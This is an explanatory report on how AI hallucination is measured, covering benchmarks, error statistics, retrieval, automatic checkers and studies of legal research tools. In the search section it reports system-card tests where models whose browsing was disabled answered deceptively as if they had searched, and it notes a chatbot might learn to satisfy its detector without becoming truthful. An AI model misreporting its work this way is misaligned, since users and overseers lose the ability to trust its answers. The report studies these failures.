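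Fable 5.2's score is also for a service that can use more than one model, and its entry is labeled "default fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's fallback could pass messages flagged by its safety filters to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the firm's benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. An organization that used the model without the fallback might get somewhat different results.

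### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the December list, at 8%. It has only 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Small models store few facts, and Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between size and accuracy. A small model can still have a low hallucination rate if it abstains on nearly every question it can't answer correctly.

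A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a small model answers 5% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It gives wrong answers to 8% of the remaining 95%, or 7.6% of all questions. Fable 5.2 has a far worse hallucination rate, but it is right in about 87% of the cases where it is clearly right or wrong. A model that refused every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which at launch would have put it fourth out of 36.

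The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on 20 has a hallucination rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original questions, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The nine-point rise makes the decline look larger than it was. The rate covers only questions the model did not answer correctly, and there were fewer of those because accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%, and the net score stayed the same.

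This quirk affects the firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that answers 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong gets about 10.04 index points from the two together. If it abstained less and got another 1% of all the questions right, with no more errors, that total would fall to 10.00. The net score does not have this flaw, but its one-point penalty for an error is too small for most high-stakes uses.

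### Choosing between two models

Suppose a company must choose between two models. Model A has Fable 5.2's results, with 79% of answers right and 12% wrong. Model B is a hypothetical, more cautious model that gets 60% right and 2% wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention or partial answer earns nothing, and an error loses *k* points, then for every hundred questions A scores 79 − 12*k* and B scores 60 − 2*k*.

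| Cost of an error (*k*) | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 58 | A |
| 1.9 | 56.2 | 56.2 | Equal |
| 3 | 43 | 54 | B |
| 10 | −41 | 40 | B |

Model B is better when a wrong answer does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Model A gives 19 more right answers than B but also 10 more wrong ones, so by choosing A the company accepts 29 extra answers, of which about 66% are right. That is worthwhile for a quiz but plainly not for drug doses, and with a penalty of 10 points per error, the company would do better using no model than using A.

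The calculation treats an abstention as harmless, which is often false. A caller who gets no answer about a suspected poisoning, for example, loses time. If each abstention or partial answer does half as much harm as a correct answer does good, the break-even point rises from 1.9 to 3.35, because B leaves 38 of every 100 questions unanswered and A leaves only 9. If a pharmacist is available to answer those questions, the true break-even point is closer to 1.9.

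Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a future version of the test could halve the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model that refuses every question would no longer rank so well. That would make the net score a better guide for casual use but a worse one for medicine or law. Buyers are better off ignoring the net score and calculating their own from the shares of right and wrong answers, with a value of *k* that suits their use.

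The ranking may also change with the subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. These differences are hard to measure precisely. An accuracy of 79% on 3,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, due to chance in which questions were chosen. An average topic has only 71 questions, which raises the margin to more than 9 points. A hospital therefore could not safely choose between two models based on a five-point difference in one branch of medicine.

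### What other tests count

Published hallucination rates range from under 1% to well over 50%, largely because the tests give models different material and define errors differently.

Like AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short questions and counts abstentions separately. OpenAI's trainers wrote questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, answered only 38% correctly. By 2025 systems with web search were scoring about 90%. SimpleQA is now little help in comparing such systems, since nearly all of them do well and some of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. Many of its questions are also about trivia, such as prizes and television episodes, and a model that does well on those may still answer questions about tax law poorly.

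The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle released in December 2025, has four parts. They test whether a model can answer questions from memory, with web search, about images, and from a long document. The overall score is the average of the four, and no model tested at launch reached 70%. A buyer can't tell from that average what kind of failure to expect, because a model that invents facts and one that misreads charts could get the same score. In the document part, the grader checks whether the document supports a response only if the response adequately addresses the user's request, so a model can't do well by giving safe but empty answers.

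HalluHard, from February 2026, tests longer conversations on legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and coding. The model must cite sources for its factual statements, and the grader checks whether each source exists and supports the statement. The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. That figure includes statements without a real, supporting source as well as false statements. It also reflects the difficulty of conversation, where an error in an early reply becomes part of the text the model works from and later replies may build on it.

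Tests of summaries produce some of the lowest hallucination rates. Vectara, a company that sells search software, gives models a document to summarize and uses a trained classifier to check whether the document supports the summary. In 2025 the best models had rates below 1% on its original set of short documents. When Vectara switched to longer and harder documents later that year, several leading models had rates above 10%. Summarizing a document is much easier than answering a closed-book question, because the document contains all the facts the model needs. The test also measures only groundedness, so a model that faithfully summarized a fraudulent medical study would pass.

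These figures are compatible, since one model could plausibly have a rate of 1% on short summaries, 30% in long cited conversations and 57% on the closed-book questions it fails to answer correctly. A buyer who wants to know how often a tool will misstate a contract needs a test in which the model reads contracts. The closed-book rate is nearly irrelevant to that question.

### Errors per claim and per answer

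The same errors can produce a low error rate per claim and a higher one per answer, because an answer usually contains several claims. OpenAI reportedly found that 0.8% of the claims made by its model GPT-5.2 were wrong, and that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one error.

If the two figures count the same kind of error, we can also use them to estimate how long the answers were. Dividing 5.8 by 0.8 gives 7.25, so the average answer had about seven claims if each faulty answer had exactly one wrong claim, and about 14 or 15 if each had two. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If errors were independent and 0.8% of claims were wrong, an answer with 25 claims would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 50 claims would have a 33% chance.

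GDP.pdf, a test from the company Surge AI that Artificial Analysis also runs, shows how wide the gap can be between success on individual criteria and success on a whole response. Models work through long professional documents, and a grader checks each response against about 13 criteria per task. The headline score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion. The best model in October 2026, Muse Wonder Full, scored 33%. If failures were independent, a model could get that score while meeting about 92% of the individual criteria. Not all of the criteria concern facts, but by the same arithmetic, a report with 13 facts, each with a 92% chance of being correct, would be free of factual errors only about a third of the time.

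Another weakness of the per-claim error rate is that padding lowers it. An answer with one false claim out of five has an error rate of 20%. If the model adds fifteen true but obvious statements, the rate falls to 5%, but the false claim is still there and is harder to find. For most high-stakes uses, the per-answer rate is more relevant, because a patient acts on the whole answer and a judge reads the whole brief. The per-claim rate matters more to an editor who checks claims one at a time and wants to know how many corrections to expect.

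### How many clean tests are enough?

Where an error could be very costly, a buyer may want evidence that errors are rarer than one in a thousand. A short test can't provide it, even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the true error rate is *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent questions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result by setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p*. The solution is very close to

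p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper bound, often called the rule of three. After 100 questions without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 clean results. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700.

The calculation applies only to the kind of question sampled, so a hospital that plans to let nurses ask a chatbot about drugs should draw its 3,000 questions at random from those nurses really ask, with their abbreviations and missing details. If it used examination questions instead, 3,000 correct answers would support a claim only about examination questions. The tests must also be independent. If the hospital writes 300 questions and words each of them in ten ways, it has closer to 300 tests than 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate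 is closer to 1% than 0.1%.

Undetected errors also weaken the result. If reviewers notice only half of the mistakes, finding none in 3,000 answers shows only that the true error rate is probably below two in a thousand. Strictly speaking, the evidence applies to the model version the hospital tested. When the developer replaces that version, as developers now do every few months, the hospital has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

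For comparison, AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions. If a model answered all of them correctly, that would be only just enough evidence of an error rate below one in a thousand on questions of that kind. No model is close to a perfect score. The test is good for measuring and comparing large error rates, but buyers in high-stakes fields often need to know about small ones.

### Answer keys and graders

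As models improve, mistakes in the answer key make up a growing share of their apparent errors. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong or disputable, which made little difference when models failed most of the questions. Artificial Analysis has not published a comparable estimate for AA-Omniscience. If 3% of its reference answers were also wrong, and Fable 5.2 had answered all of those questions correctly, then 3 of the model's 12 percentage points of error would come from the answer key. Its true accuracy would be 82%, and its hallucination rate would be 50% instead of 57%. The cautious Model B, which got 2% wrong, would be indistinguishable from a model that made no errors.

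Graders make mistakes too, and their instructions are unclear on some points. The 2025 instructions for AA-Omniscience require numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, but they give an example in which 1.75 metres counts as correct for a height of 1.73 metres. They also count 100.2 million as correct for company earnings of 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partly correct for a profit of 28 million, because it gives too much detail. Such cases are probably too rare to change the ranking, but they would matter more when measuring an error rate of one in a thousand.

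A more consequential rule in the instructions classes hedged guesses as abstentions, which carry no penalty. In one example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The response is that the model isn't aware of the answer, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The rule is sensible for a test of honesty, but in practice a hurried reader may take the first name, which is wrong.

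Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their original grader because its grades were closer to those of human graders than the grades from three alternatives, including GPT-5. Version 1.1 uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A grader could favor answers written in the style of its own developer's models, and GPT-5's role in writing the original questions raises a similar concern. Such a bias has little room to affect grades when answers are as short as a date or a name. It is a greater worry in tests like HalluHard, where the grader must interpret whole paragraphs.

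### Test questions and real questions

AA-Omniscience questions are precise, self-contained and deliberately hard, and few real questions are all three. Because the questions are so hard, Fable 5.2's 12% almost certainly overstates how often it would be wrong about everyday facts. Other features make the test easier than real use. GPT-5 removed ambiguity from the questions, but a real user may leave out the patient's age or the state where a contract was signed. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. In the original set, fewer than 2% of the questions that could be dated concerned facts first published in 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle a new voting rule or a recent court decision.

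High test scores have not guaranteed good performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of them have the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. The tasks were work assignments, not factual questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

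A stable overall score can also hide unstable answers. Artificial Analysis asks each model each question only once. It justifies this with a sample of models that it ran ten times, whose net scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, making it less than half a point on the usual scale, because changing one answer in 6,000 already moves the usual score by more than 0.005. But a model could be equally likely to be right or wrong on a tenth of the questions each time it ran, and its net score would still vary by only about 0.4 points, because the changes would mostly cancel out.

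### Weighting errors by severity

Nearly all these tests give a wrong date the same weight as a tenfold overdose. Suppose two models each make ten errors in 1,000 questions about drugs. The first gets ten approval dates wrong, and the second gets nine dates and one dose wrong. If the penalty is 1 point for a wrong date and 1,000 for a dangerous dose, the first model's total penalty is 10 points and the second's is 1,009, though their hallucination rates could be identical.

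Some newer tests partly account for the severity of errors. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest of it is. This separates material errors from minor ones but treats all material errors alike. A finer scale requires someone to decide how much worse one error is than another, and doctors or lawyers may reasonably disagree about that. Testers can at least publish the number of errors at each level of severity so that readers can apply their own weights.

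Weighting also makes sample size a more serious problem, because the errors that dominate the total are the ones a test is least likely to catch. Suppose a model answers 1,000 drug questions with ten wrong dates and no dangerous doses. By the rule of three, its true rate of dangerous doses could still be as high as three in a thousand. If a wrong date counts as one point and a dangerous dose as 1,000, three dangerous doses would add 3,000 points, 300 times the total for the errors the test found.

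## How much do search, cited sources and automatic checks help?

Web search removes most of a model's errors on short factual questions. It helps less with long answers that have to cite their sources, because models often attach real sources to claims those sources don't support. Automatic checks can catch many of the remaining errors, but several of these checks rely on varying answers or low confidence to detect an error, so they miss errors that the model repeats with high confidence.

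### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software finds relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. A chatbot with web search works this way, and so does a hospital assistant that searches the hospital's own guidelines. Suppose a tenant in Ohio has lost an eviction case and asks a chatbot how long there is to appeal. The system goes through four steps:

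1. **Query.** The model turns the message into search terms, such as "Ohio eviction appeal deadline".
2. **Search.** A search engine returns a ranked list of documents. Some systems search by meaning instead. They convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and return the passages closest to the query.
3. **Selection.** The software copies the most relevant passages into the model's input, because whole documents may be too long.
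4. **Answer.** The model writes a reply from the question and the passages, usually with links.

Even with search, the model writes its answer in the last step by predicting one word after another. The retrieved passages make the right words much more probable, but nothing forces the model to keep to them, and it may fill a gap from memory. Small failure rates at each step also add up. If four steps each worked 95% of the time, independently, and any failure spoiled the answer, only about 81% of answers would be right.

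### Where retrieval goes wrong

Many errors by models with web search come from not finding the right document. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI tested six such models on questions about BBC News reports in February 2026. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, four of the six answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when the models had no options to choose from. In 38.8% of the errors, the models failed to retrieve a useful document. In another 32.7%, they retrieved a document on the right topic whose details didn't answer the question, such as an earlier report with a different death toll.

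Search can fail when the question contains a mistake. The researchers changed one detail in each question to make it false, and added "insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. GPT-5's score fell from 85% on the original questions to 19% on the altered ones, barely above the 17% expected from random guessing. Grok 4 did best, with 70%. A patient who misremembers a drug's name may ask this kind of question.

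The document may also be out of date. One legal research tool relied on a real abortion decision after the Supreme Court had overruled the standard in it. The main search benchmarks are a poor test of this risk because their designers chose questions with stable answers. The search part of FACTS includes only questions whose answers human raters thought unlikely to change within five years (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). This rule excludes questions that matter to voters, such as when registration closes this year.

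Even when a model has the right document, it may misstate the contents. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model cites the real paper that introduced the SimpleQA test but says the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Sometimes the search doesn't happen, and the model answers as if it had. In tests for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. The older o3 gave deceptive responses in 61% of these tests and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test in which GPT-5.6 Sol was about ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to disclose that search was unavailable, with both at maximum effort. This failure should be easy to prevent, since the surrounding software can detect whether a search succeeded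 and tell the user directly.

### What search adds on benchmarks

Search helps most on short questions with a single answer. In 2025, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% wrongly without web access. Fan and colleagues report that its accuracy with search was 95.1%, close to the limit set by mistakes in the answer key.

The table shows the results of four models from 2025 on the closed-book and search parts of FACTS. The "wrong" columns show what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions.

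| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: wrong | With search: correct | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |

The two parts use different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of search on any one question. Still, the models' error rates are much closer together with search, at about 10% to 13% for all four, than closed-book, where they range from 16% to 56%. A model that can search depends less on what it learned in training. GPT-5 mini, which answered few closed-book questions correctly, made fewer errors with search than GPT-5 did, partly because it declined to answer 22.5% of the questions.

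Newer models do better, but not on every kind of search. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 85.6% on the search part of FACTS and 78.9% on the closed-book part by March 2026, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

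*LongSearchEval* (October 2026) tested models on long searches, using the same interface for all of them. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an answer precision of 68.3%. If precision has its usual meaning, the share of returned answers that are correct, nearly a third of its answers were wrong. Searching more did not reliably help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 22 searches per task and DeepSeek-V3.2 fewer than 14, but their overall scores differed by half a point.

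### Real sources, unsupported claims

HalluHard shows the effect of search more clearly, because Fan and colleagues ran the same models with and without it. Their hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that lack a real source supporting them, even if the claims are true. For coding, it is the share of responses that invent a package or function. Search cut the average rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode.

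The effect of search varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On questions about medical guidelines, Opus 4.5's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% with search. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Part of the overall gain must come from better citations rather than truer statements.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the source itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

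| Model | Wrong or invented source | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers. But GPT-5.2 attached unsupported claims to real sources almost as often as before, and these errors take the longest to check. Fan and colleagues suggest this happened partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, whereas Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias, which it could read in full. If that explanation is right, better access to documents would fix part of the problem. Both models are now about a year old, and their successors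 may already read sources more faithfully.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

Without search, or after it, a system can test an answer by asking for it again. A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. The simple safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, which abstained when two answers disagreed, relied on this. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed a finer measure in 2023, now known as semantic entropy. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

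H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model can judge. "Ten days" and "You have 10 days to appeal" therefore count as one answer.

Suppose the system asks a model ten times for the tenant's appeal deadline, with these invented results:

| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
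|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 30 days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 5 days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A developer chooses a cutoff by trying the method on questions with known answers. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system would withhold this answer or send it to a person, while a nine-to-one split, which scores 0.33, would pass. The answers must be grouped by meaning, because otherwise ten differently worded versions of the same correct answer would score 2.30, the same as ten answers that all disagreed.

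The method misses errors that the model repeats. Suppose the state had shortened its deadline from 30 days to 10 last year, and nearly all the training text gave the old rule. The model might answer "30 days" all ten times, which would give an entropy of zero. Search may not help, because ten answers written from the same outdated page will agree even more closely than ten written from memory.

Extra sampling can't catch errors that the model makes every time. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the model makes 40 of those errors every time, even a disagreement test that caught the other 60 and flagged no correct answers would leave 40 errors among 940 answers, or 4.3%.

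Comparing only a few samples also misses some errors that vary between samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, five samples have a 33% chance of all containing it, and ten have an 11% chance. The samples should also come from separate conversations. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the same conversation, where the model could see its earlier text.

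### Asking for a confidence level

Asking the model how sure it is takes much less computation than repeated sampling, since it adds one line to the answer instead of requiring ten extra answers. The system can then withhold answers with a stated confidence below, say, 90%. This works only if stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It fails on misconceptions the model has learned thoroughly, for the same reason that repeated sampling does.

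Models seem most prone to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when their training text covers a subject only slightly. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented works and tended to give wrong answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title matches nothing in the training text, while an obscure paper appears there just enough to lead the model to guess.

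### Checking claims against sources

A second model can compare each claim with outside evidence. This can catch an error that the first model makes every time, provided the evidence is correct. The simplest check confirms only that a cited web page exists, not that it supports the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that requests each address and looks for traces of missing pages in web archives. If the archives have no trace of a missing page, its address was probably invented, though archives are incomplete.

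Fan and colleagues built a more thorough checker for HalluHard. One model splits a response into separate claims, each with its cited source. Another searches for evidence up to five times per claim, stopping early if it finds enough. The software downloads the most promising pages and PDFs and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text. A model then checks whether the cited source is real and whether it supports the claim. An older checker, SAFE, uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table further down the page.

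To test the checker, two postgraduates judged whether sources supported more than 120 claims from ten responses. They agreed 92.5% of the time. The checker matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, and SAFE, another checker, matched it 81.8% of the time. With so few claims, the gap between the two checkers could be partly due to chance. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 agreed with people on only 75% of claims. OpenAI says the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. If so, the 75% figure understates the grader's quality.

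A checker that is right 88% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the checker misjudges 12% of both true and false claims. It flags 44 of the false claims and 114 of the true ones, so only 28% of its warnings are correct. Among the 842 unflagged claims, 6 are false, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. The checker is valuable if someone has time to review the 158 warnings. Without that review, deleting every flagged claim would remove 12% of the true ones.

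The checker's access to evidence also matters. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) gave web search results to five Qwen3 models, which then became better at detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations. The weaker models gained most, but even with search, some still did worse than the best models did without it. A checker also inherits any error in its sources. If the chatbot and the checker both find the page with the old appeal deadline, the checker will approve the wrong answer and the user will have more reason to believe it.

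### Detectors trained on examples

Running a large model on every claim is expensive, so some developers train a small one to recognize unsupported text. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Chundru and Biswas trained a detector on HaluEval, a set of 30,000 examples. Half are faithful responses and half are false ones that ChatGPT wrote on request. The detector classified 91.3% of the test examples correctly. Its accuracy rose to 93.2% when the researchers ran it 20 times on each example, with parts of its network randomly switched off, and averaged the results. This procedure measures the detector's uncertainty about an answer. It does not measure whether the chatbot would give the same answer again.

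The high score did not carry over to biomedical claims from another dataset, SciFact, where the same detector was right only 34.9% of the time because it labeled nearly everything a hallucination. It scored 0.515 at ranking false claims above true ones, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. A different detector, first trained on biomedical papers and then on 484 SciFact examples, reached 76.4% accuracy and a ranking score of 0.808. The test had only 106 claims, so that accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

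One reason for the poor transfer may be that the detector learned what ChatGPT's deliberate falsehoods look like. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text from question-and-answer examples, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They attribute this to implausible names and numbers in the false answers. A detector that doesn't need the source is of little use against plausible errors. The source mattered much more for summaries, where removing it lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.73.

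Chundru and Biswas also trained a very small chatbot, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to prefer HaluEval's faithful responses to its false ones. Its hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. But they measured this with their own detector, which was trained on the same dataset as the chatbot, a limitation they acknowledge. The chatbot may have become more truthful, or it may have learned to write in a style the detector accepts. Only a check by people or an independent grader could show which.

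### Deleting claims until an error target is met

A user cannot tell from any of these scores how often the answers that pass will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can provide that error rate by removing the less certain claims from an answer. It can use any confidence score, including agreement between samples or a checker's verdict.

Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% of its chatbot's answers to contain no false claims. Staff fact-check every claim in 99 past answers and record the highest score of any false claim in each answer, or zero if it has none. They sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. The software then deletes every claim in new answers that scores at or below the cutoff. A new answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that its highest-scoring false claim is at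 or below the cutoff, in which case the software deletes all its false claims.

This guarantee holds even when the chatbot confidently repeats errors, but meeting it can leave the answers useless. If more than a tenth of the checked answers contain a false claim with the maximum score, the cutoff is the maximum score and the software deletes every claim. The empty answers meet the target because they contain no false claims. Deletion can also do harm when the remaining claims are true. For example, an answer might keep a dose but lose the less certain warning about kidney disease.

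The guarantee is an average over questions like those the staff checked. If one question in ten concerned children, the chatbot could get all of those wrong and still meet the 90% target. The hospital would need to check a new set of answers if the guidelines, the model or the kinds of questions people ask changed. Stricter targets also require larger sets. To limit answers with a false claim to one in a thousand, the hospital would have to fact-check at least 999 answers, because with fewer the method can meet the target only by deleting everything.

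## How accurate are these models in legal work?

In 2024 tests, the leading legal research tools gave false or misleading answers to between a sixth and a third of questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in a 2025 comparison AI products answered research questions correctly more often than lawyers did. On longer assignments, though, the best systems of late 2026 meet every requirement only about a quarter of the time.

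### What the vendors promised

Legal research seems well suited to retrieval-augmented generation because legal publishers own large, carefully indexed libraries of cases and statutes. In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's new AI tool. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that the companies offered no data to support such claims.

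Some vendors still promise hallucination-free output. The Indian company Lexlegis did so when it entered the US market in March 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Lexlegis Enters U.S. Legal AI Arena with 'Hallucination-Free' Vow* (2026).

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't be accused of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. Another 70 concerned law that varies by jurisdiction or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

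The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only articles by the company's lawyers. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as accurate only if it was correct and its sources supported it. They classed refusals and correct answers without citations as "incomplete".

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
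|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than one in six |

With about 200 questions, the hallucination rates have margins of error of five to seven percentage points. The grading adds some uncertainty too. A fourth person, using only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict 85.4% of the time.

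Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a complete answer, so it had few chances to hallucinate, and its overall hallucination rate, which is similar to that of Lexis+ AI, makes it look safer than it is. Excluding incomplete answers, hallucinations make up about 21% of answers from Lexis+ AI, 44% from Westlaw and nearly half from Ask Practical Law AI. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search, so retrieval helped, but their rates remained well above zero.

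Westlaw's tool also produced the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's and its risk per word had stayed the same, its hallucination rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%. Length therefore explains roughly half of the gap between the two, but a lawyer still has to check the extra words.

The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises and less accurate on those that resemble lawyers' ordinary work. Excluding the false-premise questions on the grounds that paying customers seldom ask them, as a vendor might suggest, would therefore have lowered the tools' overall accuracy.

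The study's age is a more serious problem. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems. Those figures describe products from more than two years ago, and current rates could be much lower.

### How an answer can reverse a case

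One of Westlaw's errors concerned fraudulent loans. If a borrower who lied to get a mortgage stops paying and the bank takes the house, a federal court orders the borrower to repay the bank's loss, minus any part of the bank's property that it has got back. Westlaw's answer was that taking the house counts as getting back part of the loan, and it cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*.

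*Robers* held the opposite. The bank lost money, so only money counts as a return of its property, and the bank gets none until it sells the house. Suppose the loan was $200,000, and the house was worth $150,000 when the bank took it but later sold for $110,000. Ignoring interest and costs, the borrower would owe $50,000 under the tool's version of the law and $90,000 under *Robers*.

The case is real and deals with exactly this question, so a lawyer would have had to read the opinion to discover the mistake.

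Judges often describe an argument or a lower court's ruling at length before rejecting it, and the tools had trouble distinguishing such passages from the court's own conclusion. Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a sentencing provision unconstitutional, when the court had in fact rejected a defendant's argument that it was. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as valid law and cited the decision that struck it down. Westlaw's tool also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. A search engine that looks for similar text will find the right case in many of these examples, but it can't identify which sentences in the case state the law.

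### AI tools against lawyers

Lawyers make mistakes too, so a law firm also needs to know how its own staff would do on the same questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, made this comparison in October 2025. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, Vals gave 210 research questions to a group of lawyers and to four products: ChatGPT and the specialist tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms and academics marked the answers blind.

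The lawyers were right 71% of the time, while the four products were right between 79% and 81% of the time. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, and the products took seconds or minutes. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist tools but scored 70% for the quality of its sources, compared with their average of 76%. Vals attributes this difference to the specialist tools' access to private legal databases. The lawyers still did better on about a third of the question types, particularly those that required reconciling conflicting authorities or distinguishing similar precedents. Every product struggled with questions that covered the law of several states.

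These accuracy figures are not comparable with Stanford's. Vals scored sources separately, so a correct answer that cited the wrong case could count as accurate, whereas Magesh and colleagues would have counted it as a hallucination. The sample was also small. If graders marked each answer simply right or wrong, the products' nine-point lead over the lawyers is only slightly larger than the margin of error, and the differences between the products are too small to be meaningful.

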